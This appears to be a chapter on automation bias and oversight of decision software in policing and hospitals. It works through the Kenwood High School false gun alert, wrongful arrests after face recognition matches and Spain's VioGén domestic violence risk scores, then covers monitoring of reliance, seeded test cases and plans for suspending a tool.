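In police work, a tool's output often passes through several people before anyone acts on it, and any of them may drop a caveat or miss a correction. An officer who answers a call about a gun has usually not seen the camera image that prompted it, and a judge who signs an arrest warrant has rarely seen the list of faces that a search returned. In the cases below, the time available to correct the error was 17 minutes at a school in Maryland, seven weeks for a woman near Madrid and nearly eight months in a Florida arrest.

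### The cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera feeds for objects that look like guns. Two groups are supposed to check an alarm before it reaches the police. The company's monitoring staff look first and decide whether to forward it, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The district's safety staff then either validate the alarm and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alarms and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025).

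On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating crisps. The district gives this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
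| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. |

According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

The software was wrong and the company's reviewers let the mistake through, but the next three people caught it within two minutes. Human review had worked by 7:06, but recovery failed afterwards, when the cancellation did not register with the principal.

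Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video on a phone and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in could cause someone to miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

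The police had also received the correction. Ten of the fifteen people who received the alert were from the police department, and a police representative had helped cancel it. The precinct still sent officers 11 minutes later. By then the alert had become an ordinary report of an armed person, which gave a dispatcher no reason to check whether it had been withdrawn. The inspector general noted that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

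### How often the alarms were right

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. These figures imply that fewer than four in every 10,000 initial flags required notifying the police.

The students' lawsuit treats the second figure as a false-alarm rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the problem, because some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But the figure is the right one for a principal deciding whether to summon armed officers, because before anyone had looked at the picture, the chance that a forwarded alert warranted a police response was below one in a hundred. According to the lawsuit, the software put the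 probability of a gun at 90%. If alerts with that score were no more reliable than the rest, the score was badly miscalibrated, and anyone who believed it would have trusted the software far too much.

A 1% chance justified having someone check the image immediately, as the safety staff did, but it was a poor reason to draw a weapon.

The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias. Allen is Black, and his family suspects that his race played a part. The inspector general reasoned that the software analyzes moving objects and ignores race and gender, and that it reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. This shows that race was not an input, but finding out whether the software makes false alarms equally often for everyone would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups of pupils. Allen's grandfather also wondered whether the principal would have called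 the police about white pupils, which examining the software cannot answer.

### Who was at fault

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual officials. Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group representing them, describes their allegations that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four. The plaintiffs want damages and an order barring the schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations.

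The complaint also accuses officials of having "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*), but the known facts support a narrower charge. The district had a protocol, and it worked for two minutes. But the district couldn't produce attendance records showing that it had trained principals to use it, and the design let someone with no role in the decision restart an alarm that the responsible people had closed.

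Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. In a report carried by ArcaMax, the superintendent said the system "did what it was supposed to do", and the police called their officers' response appropriate given the information they had.

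Each of these defences may be true of its own part of the chain. The software is supposed to flag doubtful objects, the reviewers did cancel the alert, and officers who hear that someone has a gun have to take it seriously. But apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that a cancelled alert stayed cancelled. A deployer who asks only whether each party did its job could miss this gap and conclude that nothing needs to change.

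The district's main response was retraining, a weak remedy on its own. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. Each additional recipient is another person who could miss a cancellation and pass the alarm on to the police. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with three recipients and 26% with 15.

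Extra recipients can also catch a wrong cancellation, and a principal who can see a real gun through the window must be free to call the police. But anyone who reopens a cancelled alarm should see that it is no longer active. The simplest way to do this is to replace the alarm with the cancellation, so that the old link shows the word "cancelled" instead of a picture that looks like a gun. Principals also need a phone number that somebody answers, since the principal in this case apparently tried to reach the safety staff.

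### Antioch High School and the alarm that never came

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, and then himself. The school used Omnilert's gun-detection software. In May 2026, a pupil injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the system. The suit alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how far detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the gun is visible. No court has established that these allegations are true.

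At Kenwood, several people had a chance to correct the software. When software misses a gun, nobody has that chance, because there is no image to review or message to question. Whether misplaced trust contributed to the harm at Antioch depends on whether the school reduced other precautions because it had the software, which is unclear from the allegations. If the school kept the same guards, doors and searches, the software merely failed to help, but if it cut back on any of them, pupils were less safe than they would have been without the software.

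Making the software more sensitive would help only with guns that a camera can see, and it would produce more false alarms like the one at Kenwood. Staff could stage tests with a replica gun at every camera and at different times of day to learn which entrances still depend on people to spot weapons.

A county councillor who reviewed the Kenwood case said the schools and police had shared examples in which Omnilert's software captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement does not describe them. A school district cannot tell from these examples or from the lawsuit how many of the guns carried past its cameras the software detects.

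### Why a face search always finds someone

A face recognition search begins with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a surveillance camera. Software converts the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for faces in a database, and returns the most similar faces, ranked by a similarity score. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) explains that this misleads investigators because the search returns the nearest faces whether or not the culprit is in the database. Everyone on the list is innocent if the culprit is not in the database, and even if he is, he may rank well below innocent people.

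In a larger face-recognition database, the closest innocent match looks more like the culprit. If only one stranger in a million resembled the culprit closely enough to fool a careful officer, a database of 38 million people would contain about 38 such strangers. FACES, the system Florida's police use, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs.

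The score is also easy to misread as the chance that the pictures show the same person. A 93% match means only that two strings of numbers are close by that program's own measure. No officer could work out the chance of a correct match from the score alone.

Police often look for confirmation by showing a witness a photo line-up that includes the software's top match. For the other photographs, called fillers, they choose people who are known to be innocent and look like the suspect. But the software selected the suspect because he looks like the culprit, so he will probably resemble the culprit more than any filler does. A witness who picks him is reacting to the same likeness that the software found.

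Some invented figures show how much weaker a witness's identification becomes when software chose the suspect by his face. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time, and would pick an innocent man 10% of the time if police suspected him for an unrelated reason, such as the car he drives. Being picked is then six times as likely if the man is guilty, so it raises a 10% probability of guilt to 40%. Now suppose software chose the innocent man because he looks like the culprit, and the witness would pick him 40% of the time. Being picked is then only one and a half times as likely if the man is guilty, so it raises the same 10% to about 14%. A detective who treats the software match and the witness's identification as independent evidence makes the same mistake as a hospital that counts a reader who follows the software as a second reader.

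According to the complaint, 15 wrongful arrests in the United States are known to have followed a false match by software, and in more than half of them, witnesses at a line-up picked the lookalike the software had matched.

### Robert Dillon's arrest

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing the police forces involved. The account below is from his side.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told the detective in charge that a facial recognition search had produced a "93% match" to Dillon. In January 2024, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. The investigation was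 then inactive for six months. A judge signed a warrant on 1 August, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home that month. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his bond. Prosecutors charged him but dropped the case months later.

The police had many opportunities to discover the mistake in that time.

| Opportunity | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|
| The picture | It was a low-resolution photograph of a screen, with the face turned and partly in shadow. Nobody checked whether it was good enough to search with. |
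| The rest of the list | The sergeant did not pass on how many other candidates there were or how they scored, and the detective did not ask. |
| The manager's first statement | She called the man a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. |
| Dillon himself | He told the detective by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Nobody compared the scar with the footage. |
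| Number-plate cameras | They had recorded neither of his vehicles anywhere in the county over three days. |
| The restaurant's records | The man had apparently ordered online or through an app. Nobody asked for the account or payment details. |
| The judge | The warrant application left out the poor picture, the "regular customer" remark, the phone call and the number-plate search. |

The only evidence supporting the match was the line-up, which was not independent of it. The independent evidence pointed away from Dillon, though the number-plate result was weak on its own because he could have travelled in someone else's car. The order records would have been the best check because they might have named the actual customer.

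The detective had the information to correct the error but never did, whereas at Kenwood someone made the correction but it did not reach the people who needed it. Dillon recalls the detective telling him on the phone that he was looking at the footage and was convinced. The judge, the last person who could have stopped the arrest, received only the evidence supporting it.

It is hard to say how much of this was automation bias. A detective who ignored contrary evidence about a computer match might also have ignored it about an anonymous tip, and according to the complaint, this detective had a history of poor judgement. But the software supplied a name from 300 miles away that no ordinary inquiry would have produced, along with a percentage that looked like a measurement and then went into the warrant application.

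Other cases were similar. The complaint says that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used a false match to have Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested for car theft, and that he spent nearly three months in jail. In July 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, asked for the arrest of Angela Lipps, who was at home in Tennessee. The distance should have prompted questions in all three cases because a large database, unlike a list of local suspects, will readily produce someone who has never been near the scene.

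Clearing a person's name also depends on the correction reaching the places that hold the record. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man called Nick whom Jacksonville officers wrongly identified. A judge ordered the police to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed was still there. Dillon's mugshot also remains online.

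### The Osorio ruling and what counts as corroboration

In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. Police had arrested the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also ruled that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, cannot claim immunity at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not settle the disputed facts.

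The search reportedly pointed to two men: Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and someone else with a Facebook profile. The suit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio, according to the newsletter *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). If the search did point to two men, the result itself showed that at least one match was wrong.

The ruling might not have helped Dillon, because the police could say that the manager had corroborated the match by picking him out. Detroit and Indiana address this by prohibiting arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. Any force that adopts the Kentucky principle without that prohibition would still permit the procedure that led to most of the known wrongful arrests.

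Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not been enough. Police in Jacksonville Beach and in Florence, where Kilmer works, both had written policies saying this, but Jacksonville Beach's policy did not say how officers should follow up a lead. In Reno, an officer testified that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that he had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

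Police can also omit the warning that comes with a facial recognition match when they ask a judge for a search warrant. In a Cleveland murder case, a detective seeking to search the home of a man named Tolbert wrote that police had "received an identification" of him. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief by defence lawyers, says that the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead, and that the facial recognition search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". Officers found evidence in the home, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. The trial judge excluded the evidence and the prosecution appealed, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*.

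The Cleveland case also shows why police want face recognition. It can supply a name when they have only a picture, and in this case the name led them to what they considered evidence of a murder. If Tolbert is guilty, police may fail to convict him because they concealed the face recognition search from the judge. Police who value the technology therefore have as much reason as anyone to disclose how they used it.

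### Fifteen arrests out of how many?

Defenders of face recognition can point out that 15 known wrongful arrests are very few for a technology used so widely. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. Critics reply that each case involves a serious harm and that many more may be hidden. The error rate is unknown because the count of mistakes is incomplete and nobody has published a figure for total police use of the technology.

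A deployer needs to know how many people police arrested after a match, how many of them were the wrong person, and how many crimes police solved that they would otherwise have left unsolved. The number of searches is the wrong denominator for the rate of wrongful arrests, since most searches may never lead to an arrest. The complaint alleges, without direct evidence, that the sheriff's office running FACES does no internal audits of the system's accuracy or of how other forces use it.

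The numerator is certainly too low. The complaint does not list Osorio's case, although police had arrested him two years earlier. People can complain about a false match only if they learn of it, and the Cleveland detective's application did not mention face recognition. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty to avoid a trial.

Having a trained person check the match is at best a partial safeguard. The complaint cites simulated tasks in which even professional face examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on average. Those examiners could compare the faces themselves, while the judge in Dillon's case had only a percentage.

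### Scoring the danger to victims of domestic violence

Software that scores risk can also persuade police to do too little. Spain's police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate how likely a man who has abused his partner or former partner is to attack her again. An officer enters answers to a questionnaire, and the software returns one of five risk grades, from negligible to extreme, which guides how much protection the woman receives. The officer can raise the grade if the evidence warrants it.

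Spanish police use software to score the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. Officers kept the software's score about 95% of the time, according to *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe*, a New York Times investigation by Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024). It describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her in January 2022 at their home near Madrid. The software rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

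Of the about 814,000 victims in the VioGén system, 247 women had reportedly been killed by a current or former partner after it assessed them. A judicial review examined 98 of the killings and found that the software had rated 55 of the women (56%) as low or negligible risk.

That figure is alarming, but the scores could still be informative. Suppose 80% of all the women assessed received one of the two lowest grades. The other 20% would then account for 44% of the deaths, so a woman in the higher grades would be about three times as likely to be killed as a woman in the lower ones. Most of the deaths would still occur among women graded low-risk because there are so many of them. If protection saved some of the women with high scores, the software was also better at identifying women at risk than the deaths suggest.

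The 95% is equally hard to interpret, because agreement alone doesn't measure over-reliance. Measuring it requires knowing how often officers raised scores that were too low. Spain could estimate this from the files of women who were attacked again after a low score, by checking whether the officer had information that pointed to greater danger but didn't raise the score.

The grade is also mainly a forecast of further violence, and killings are far rarer, at about three per 10,000 women assessed. A woman can be at fairly low risk of another assault and still face a man who would kill her if he attacked again. An officer who reads "low" as "safe" makes the same mistake as the emergency doctor with the clean scan report.

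VioGén 2, which replaced the system in 2025, dropped the "negligible" rating, so a woman who reports abuse now gets at least a "low" rating. Officers no longer see the rating most likely to make them think no action is needed. But this change can't by itself make the software better at identifying which women rated "low" are in danger, and officers may come to treat "low" as they treated "negligible".

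### Checks before force, arrest or refusal of protection

Each use needs a check at the point where the harm becomes hard to reverse.

| Before police | Someone has to | A correction has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Point guns at a suspect | Confirm that the alert is still active and look at the original video | The dispatcher and the officers on their way |
| Arrest someone after a face match | Find evidence that does not depend on the person's face | The judge, the prosecutor and, later, every record of the arrest |
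| Refuse or reduce protection | Record a judgement of the danger before seeing the score | Whoever decides on patrols and contact with the victim |

Checking whether a gun alert is false must not delay the response to a real gun. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. Under the second proposal, people could die if the gun was real and the safety office did not answer the phone. It would be safer for officers to set off at once while the dispatcher checks, since they can turn back if the alert is false. If officers know that software raised the alarm, and that fewer than one alert in a hundred has required a police response, they can also look at the pupil's hands before deciding whether to draw their guns.

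The committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That requirement is sensible when someone has only reviewed the same image again, but it should not apply to a teacher who has just seen a gun.

An arrest after a face match is seldom so urgent. Police believed Dillon had tried to abduct a child but did not arrest him for nearly eight months, so they had time to ask a restaurant who had paid for a meal. Suitable evidence includes phone location, payment records, fingerprints, and whether a suspect's scar appears in the footage. The warrant application should contain the picture, the number of candidates, their scores, and any evidence against the match. A supervisor who has not seen the match can test the case by asking what grounds for suspicion there would be if the software had never named anyone. In Dillon's case, there would have been no reason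 to suspect him.

When police decide how much protection to give a victim, the simplest safeguard is to allow the minimum response to a low score only when the officer's own assessment agrees with it. If the victim says the suspect has threatened to kill her, or the officer is uneasy for reasons the questionnaire did not cover, a second officer should review the case without seeing the score. The force also needs to set a date for the next assessment and bring it forward when something changes, such as the suspect's release from custody. Files of women who were seriously attacked after a low rating would make good seeded errors for testing officers, because the force already knows how those cases ended.

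## Watching reliance once the tool is in use

A tool that passed its silent trial can get worse after launch, and the people who use it can become less careful about checking its output. Managers may not notice either change, because a hospital where staff accept every output looks much like one where the tool is always right.

In a 2024 national survey, 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, gives 58.1% as the share that monitored at all, which appears to be the survey's figure for all or most. It adds that most of those hospitals had no continuous way to detect drift, or changes over time in the tool's data or performance. Only about half the hospitals answered the survey.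 Its questions were about the models, so a hospital could answer yes without knowing how often its doctors accept wrong output.

Researchers seldom measure this either. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. Override rates in those four ranged from 12% to 38%.

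### Reading the override rate

An override is a decision that goes against the tool's output. Software can log overrides automatically, so they are an obvious thing to count. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and staff override it 300 times. Even if every override was right, staff accepted 200 errors (40%). If only half were right, staff accepted 350 errors (70%) and rejected 150 correct outputs. If none were right, they accepted all 500 errors.

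lowest possible share of errors accepted = 1 − overrides / tool errors

The log records only overrides, so the number of errors has to come from another source, and the estimate from the silent trial goes out of date. If the tool had improved and made only 200 errors, staff could have caught every error with the same 300 overrides. A low override rate can therefore mean either that the tool is good or that staff are inattentive.

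A steady override rate is not reassuring either. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four became less reliable, although nobody had changed them. Two had logs of how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, and these responses showed no clear link to the decline. Two systems are too few to be sure, but staff may well have kept responding the same way to tools that deserved less trust.

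Logs can also be an inaccurate record of how people use a tool. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 imaging tools at the Mayo Clinic, where radiologists can accept or reject some tools' results with a click. A sudden jump in clicks on one tool came from a single new user, who was handling its results by mistake while looking for another tool's. Radiologists could also use a result without clicking anything.

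### Finding the errors people accepted

The most direct remedy is to re-review a random sample of cases, including those the tool dismissed. A sample of only alarms and overrides would leave out the bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Suppose reviewers check all 300 overrides and find that 200 correctly rejected an error. They then re-read a random 500 of the 9,700 accepted outputs and find 15 wrong, or 3%, which implies about 291 accepted errors. Adding the 200 that staff caught gives 491 errors, of which staff accepted 59%. Because the reviewers found only 15 errors in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, but even the low end means staff are missing a large share of the errors.

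As with any second check, the reviewers should not know the earlier verdicts. They should also not know what happened to the patient. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, note that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists missed on earlier mammograms range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew that cancer had appeared later.

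Random sampling finds few misses when they are as rare as those of the triage tool described earlier. A SOC can sample more heavily from dismissals that scored just below the threshold. It still needs to sample some dismissals at random, because the tool may have given an attack a very low score.

Three other measures help, but each can mislead.

| Measure | What it is good for | How it misleads |
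|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Finding verdicts that came too fast for anyone to have looked at the evidence | An expert can be quick on an easy case, and a slow verdict may only mean that the phone rang |
| Agreement, split by whether the tool was right | Separating over-reliance from under-reliance | A person who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone |
| Outcome follow-up | Finding errors that nobody noticed at the time | Results come late, and a correct warning can look false if treatment prevented the harm |

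Recording a first judgement deals with the problem in the second row, as it did in the local test before launch, but live software often doesn't record one. A hospital could collect some by hiding the output on a random one scan in 50 until the radiologist has entered a finding. The software would then show its result before the report went out, so the patient would still benefit from it.

Following up on outcomes is slow even when it works. In the systems Kopanitsa studied, it took one to three days to confirm that a patient had deteriorated and two to eight weeks to confirm some diagnoses.

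### False weapons in real bags

Long before modern AI, airports had to check whether screeners were still paying attention, with hardly any real weapons to judge by. Many use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots a weapon presses a button, and the system shows whether it added the image. If it did not, staff treat the weapon as real, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). A screener who misses an added weapon also finds out immediately.

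The main measure is the hit rate, the share of false weapons that a screener detects. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

TIP also makes weapons seem less rare. When targets are rare, people decide sooner that nothing is there, look at fewer objects and hesitate to report doubtful ones, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This is usually sensible, since nearly all doubtful objects are harmless, but people miss more targets as a result.

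Evans and colleagues showed how large the effect might be in medicine. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read just those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work. The radiologists knew that the later session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

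Planting more targets can reduce these misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on one screen in ten. When the researchers added 50 extra screens with known answers and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with no clear rise in false alarms. But when students had to look for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the letter that the researchers planted more often. A hospital that plants only large bleeds may therefore do little to help staff detect thin ones.

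Planted cases are also a doubtful substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two people reading every image with one person reading half as many real images plus many planted ones. It used simplified laboratory tasks and no radiologists. In its more realistic experiment, the planted images led to more detections but also more false alarms, and did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes.

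### Vigilance over a shift

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, on the assumption that attention fades. TIP data can be used to test this in real work. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 airport screeners could work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Over four months, the hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. The long-session group could stop when tired, and its sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the study does not show that everyone can screen safely for an hour.

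Detection did fall with time when the workload was heavy. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of false weapons at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. A SOC or radiology department should therefore consider workload and shift length together.

Screeners in the four-month study got faster during a session at every workload, but their hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. A manager who sees decisions speeding up has reason to test screeners' detection, but can't assume it has fallen. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload and the other measured factors combined. Helping the weakest performers may therefore achieve more than shortening everyone's shift.

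### What a good TIP score is worth

A fake weapon may be easier to find than a real one. In a 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images. About a third looked wrong, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

A later experiment with 83 screeners suggests this is a small problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that removing badly aligned weapons would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered much more. Detection was about ten points lower when they left out the simplest bags, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one. An airport could use realistic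 pictures of weapons and still overestimate its security because the software puts too many of them in simple bags.

### Copying the method elsewhere

An airport can plant a gun to test whether a screener finds it. A test of reliance on AI must also include a wrong result from the tool, such as a thin bleed marked normal. If the software correctly flags a planted bleed, a radiologist who reports it may only have followed the flag.

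Hospitals should plant whole archived cases under invented names and never add a false bleed to a real patient's scan. The false bleed could cover a real one, distract the radiologist from another injury or end up in the patient's record. In Buser and colleagues' study, someone rescreened every bag whose X-ray had shown a false weapon. Rescreening a bag takes seconds, but a hospital would have to pay for another full reading of the scan.

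Evans and colleagues' safeguards are a good starting point. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and the system kept planted cases out of official reports by telling anyone who tried to file a final abnormal report that the case was a test. But these were screening mammograms, which the radiologists read hours or days after the X-ray. In an emergency department, a radiologist who sees a bleed may phone a surgeon before writing anything, so a planted case could take a surgeon away from a real patient. Archived cases read in a separate session are safer in that setting.

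Hospitals will also struggle to score individuals. The long-session screeners in Buser and colleagues' study saw a false weapon in about one bag in 45, for an average of 287 false weapons each. Each radiologist in the mammography study saw only about eight planted cases, roughly half of them with cancer. Missing one of four cancers is almost no evidence of a radiologist's skill, so a hospital should use results like these to judge the department and the tool.

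In a SOC, a planted alert could set off automatic containment and shut down a working server. An analyst might also dismiss a real attack as another test. The label that identifies planted alerts has to stay hidden from analysts and out of attackers' reach, since an intruder could copy it to disguise an attack as a test. As at airports, analysts should treat every alert as real until the system confirms that it planted the alert. Staff also need to know how to ask for that confirmation. Maxwell (2004) drew this lesson from a false weapon on a scanner at Miami airport.

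### Drift and updates

One of Kopanitsa's systems predicted which hospital patients would soon need intensive care. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, barely changed in the first six months, from 0.82 to 0.81, and then fell to 0.78. Its calibration slope, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes, fell sooner and further, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed little wrong in those six months, even though doctors acting on a fixed risk threshold could already have been treating too many or too few patients.

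The decline was more strongly linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients. This does not prove that bad data caused the decline, but a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, weeks before it knows some of the outcomes. A rise in missing blood results is a good reason to warn doctors that the score may be less reliable than usual.

A tool can also stop without anyone noticing. At the Mayo Clinic, weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the software that sent images to the tool no longer recognised those scans. Such a failure is especially dangerous with a background checker, which displays nothing when it agrees with the doctor. Unless the screen shows "not checked", the doctor may assume the tool checked the case and agreed.

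An update can make a tool more accurate but leave its users' trust less well calibrated. Suppose a new version of the scan software is wrong on 3% of scans instead of 5%, but two-thirds of its errors are on scans the old version got right. Radiologists who have learned to check for the thin bleeds the old version missed won't know to look for most of the new version's mistakes.

Before switching, the hospital can run the new version alongside the old one, with its results hidden, and examine the scans on which the two disagree. It should then repeat the test with seeded errors, using the new version's misses, and show radiologists what has changed. The vendor contract needs to prohibit automatic updates and let the hospital go back to the old version.

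### Practice and near misses

Staff need regular practice without the tool because it may fail one day and it is unclear from the colonoscopy studies whether relying on AI erodes skill. They get some practice from the scans on which the software hides its result, but a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see only about one of these daily. Occasional sessions without the tool are a better test of whether the department can keep up. If the software still checks each report before it goes out during these sessions, patients keep most of its protection.

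A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm. The Mayo Clinic encourages staff to report errors in a tool's output through its IT ticket system. Software sorts the reports by severity, and IT staff investigate the cause and tell whoever reported the problem when they have fixed it. People are probably more likely to keep reporting problems if they hear back.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how willing people are to report. If a tool is wrong on 5% of scans and nobody has reported an error for a month, staff are either not noticing the errors or not reporting them. The content of the reports is more useful, so each one should record what the tool displayed, which version was running, what the operator decided and who caught the error. If emergency doctors are catching most of the missed bleeds, the radiologists' check is weaker than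 the hospital thinks. The reported errors can also be used as realistic seeded errors in the next test.

### Suspending the tool

Before launching a tool, while nobody yet depends on it, an organization should decide what would justify switching it off. The aviation authorities allowed Buser and colleagues to lengthen screening sessions only if they monitored detection regularly and stopped at once if security was at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists several responses to a decline in performance, from recalibrating or retraining the model to restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. A plan for the scan software might look like this.

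| What happens | Immediate response | Before going back to normal |
|---|---|---|
| The software stops producing results | Tell staff and start the fallback | Process the scans it missed |
| Missing or late data exceed the agreed limit | Hide the affected scores | Fix the data and check recent cases |
| Staff accept more seeded errors than the agreed limit | Show results only after the radiologist has reported | Repeat the test |
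| The software misses several similar bleeds in a week | Suspend it for that kind of scan | Find the cause and test the correction on old and new cases |
| An update causes unexplained changes | Return to the old version | Run the new version unseen again |

For most measures, a first warning should lead to a quick investigation. The hospital should suspend the tool if the investigation confirms the problem, or if a wrong output could do irreversible harm before the investigation ends. A hospital that checks 20 measures a week, each with a 5% chance of crossing its limit by accident, will get one false warning a week on average, and switching off a useful tool also harms patients.

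The senior person on duty needs the authority to suspend the tool at any hour without calling a manager. Someone else should decide when to restart it, because the people who have been struggling without it will want it back.

The fallback will probably be slower. When one of the Mayo Clinic's tools failed to outline the arteries of the head and neck, specialists did the work from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. A department that has cut its staff to match the faster time would soon fall behind. A rehearsal, ideally on a busy night, would show how quickly the queue grows, whether staff can still find the old worklist and whom they can call in to help.

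A SOC that receives 3,000 alerts a day cannot go back to reading them all by hand. Its plan has to specify which alerts analysts will read first, which automatic containment steps will stay on, and who can approve leaving the rest unread.

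## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

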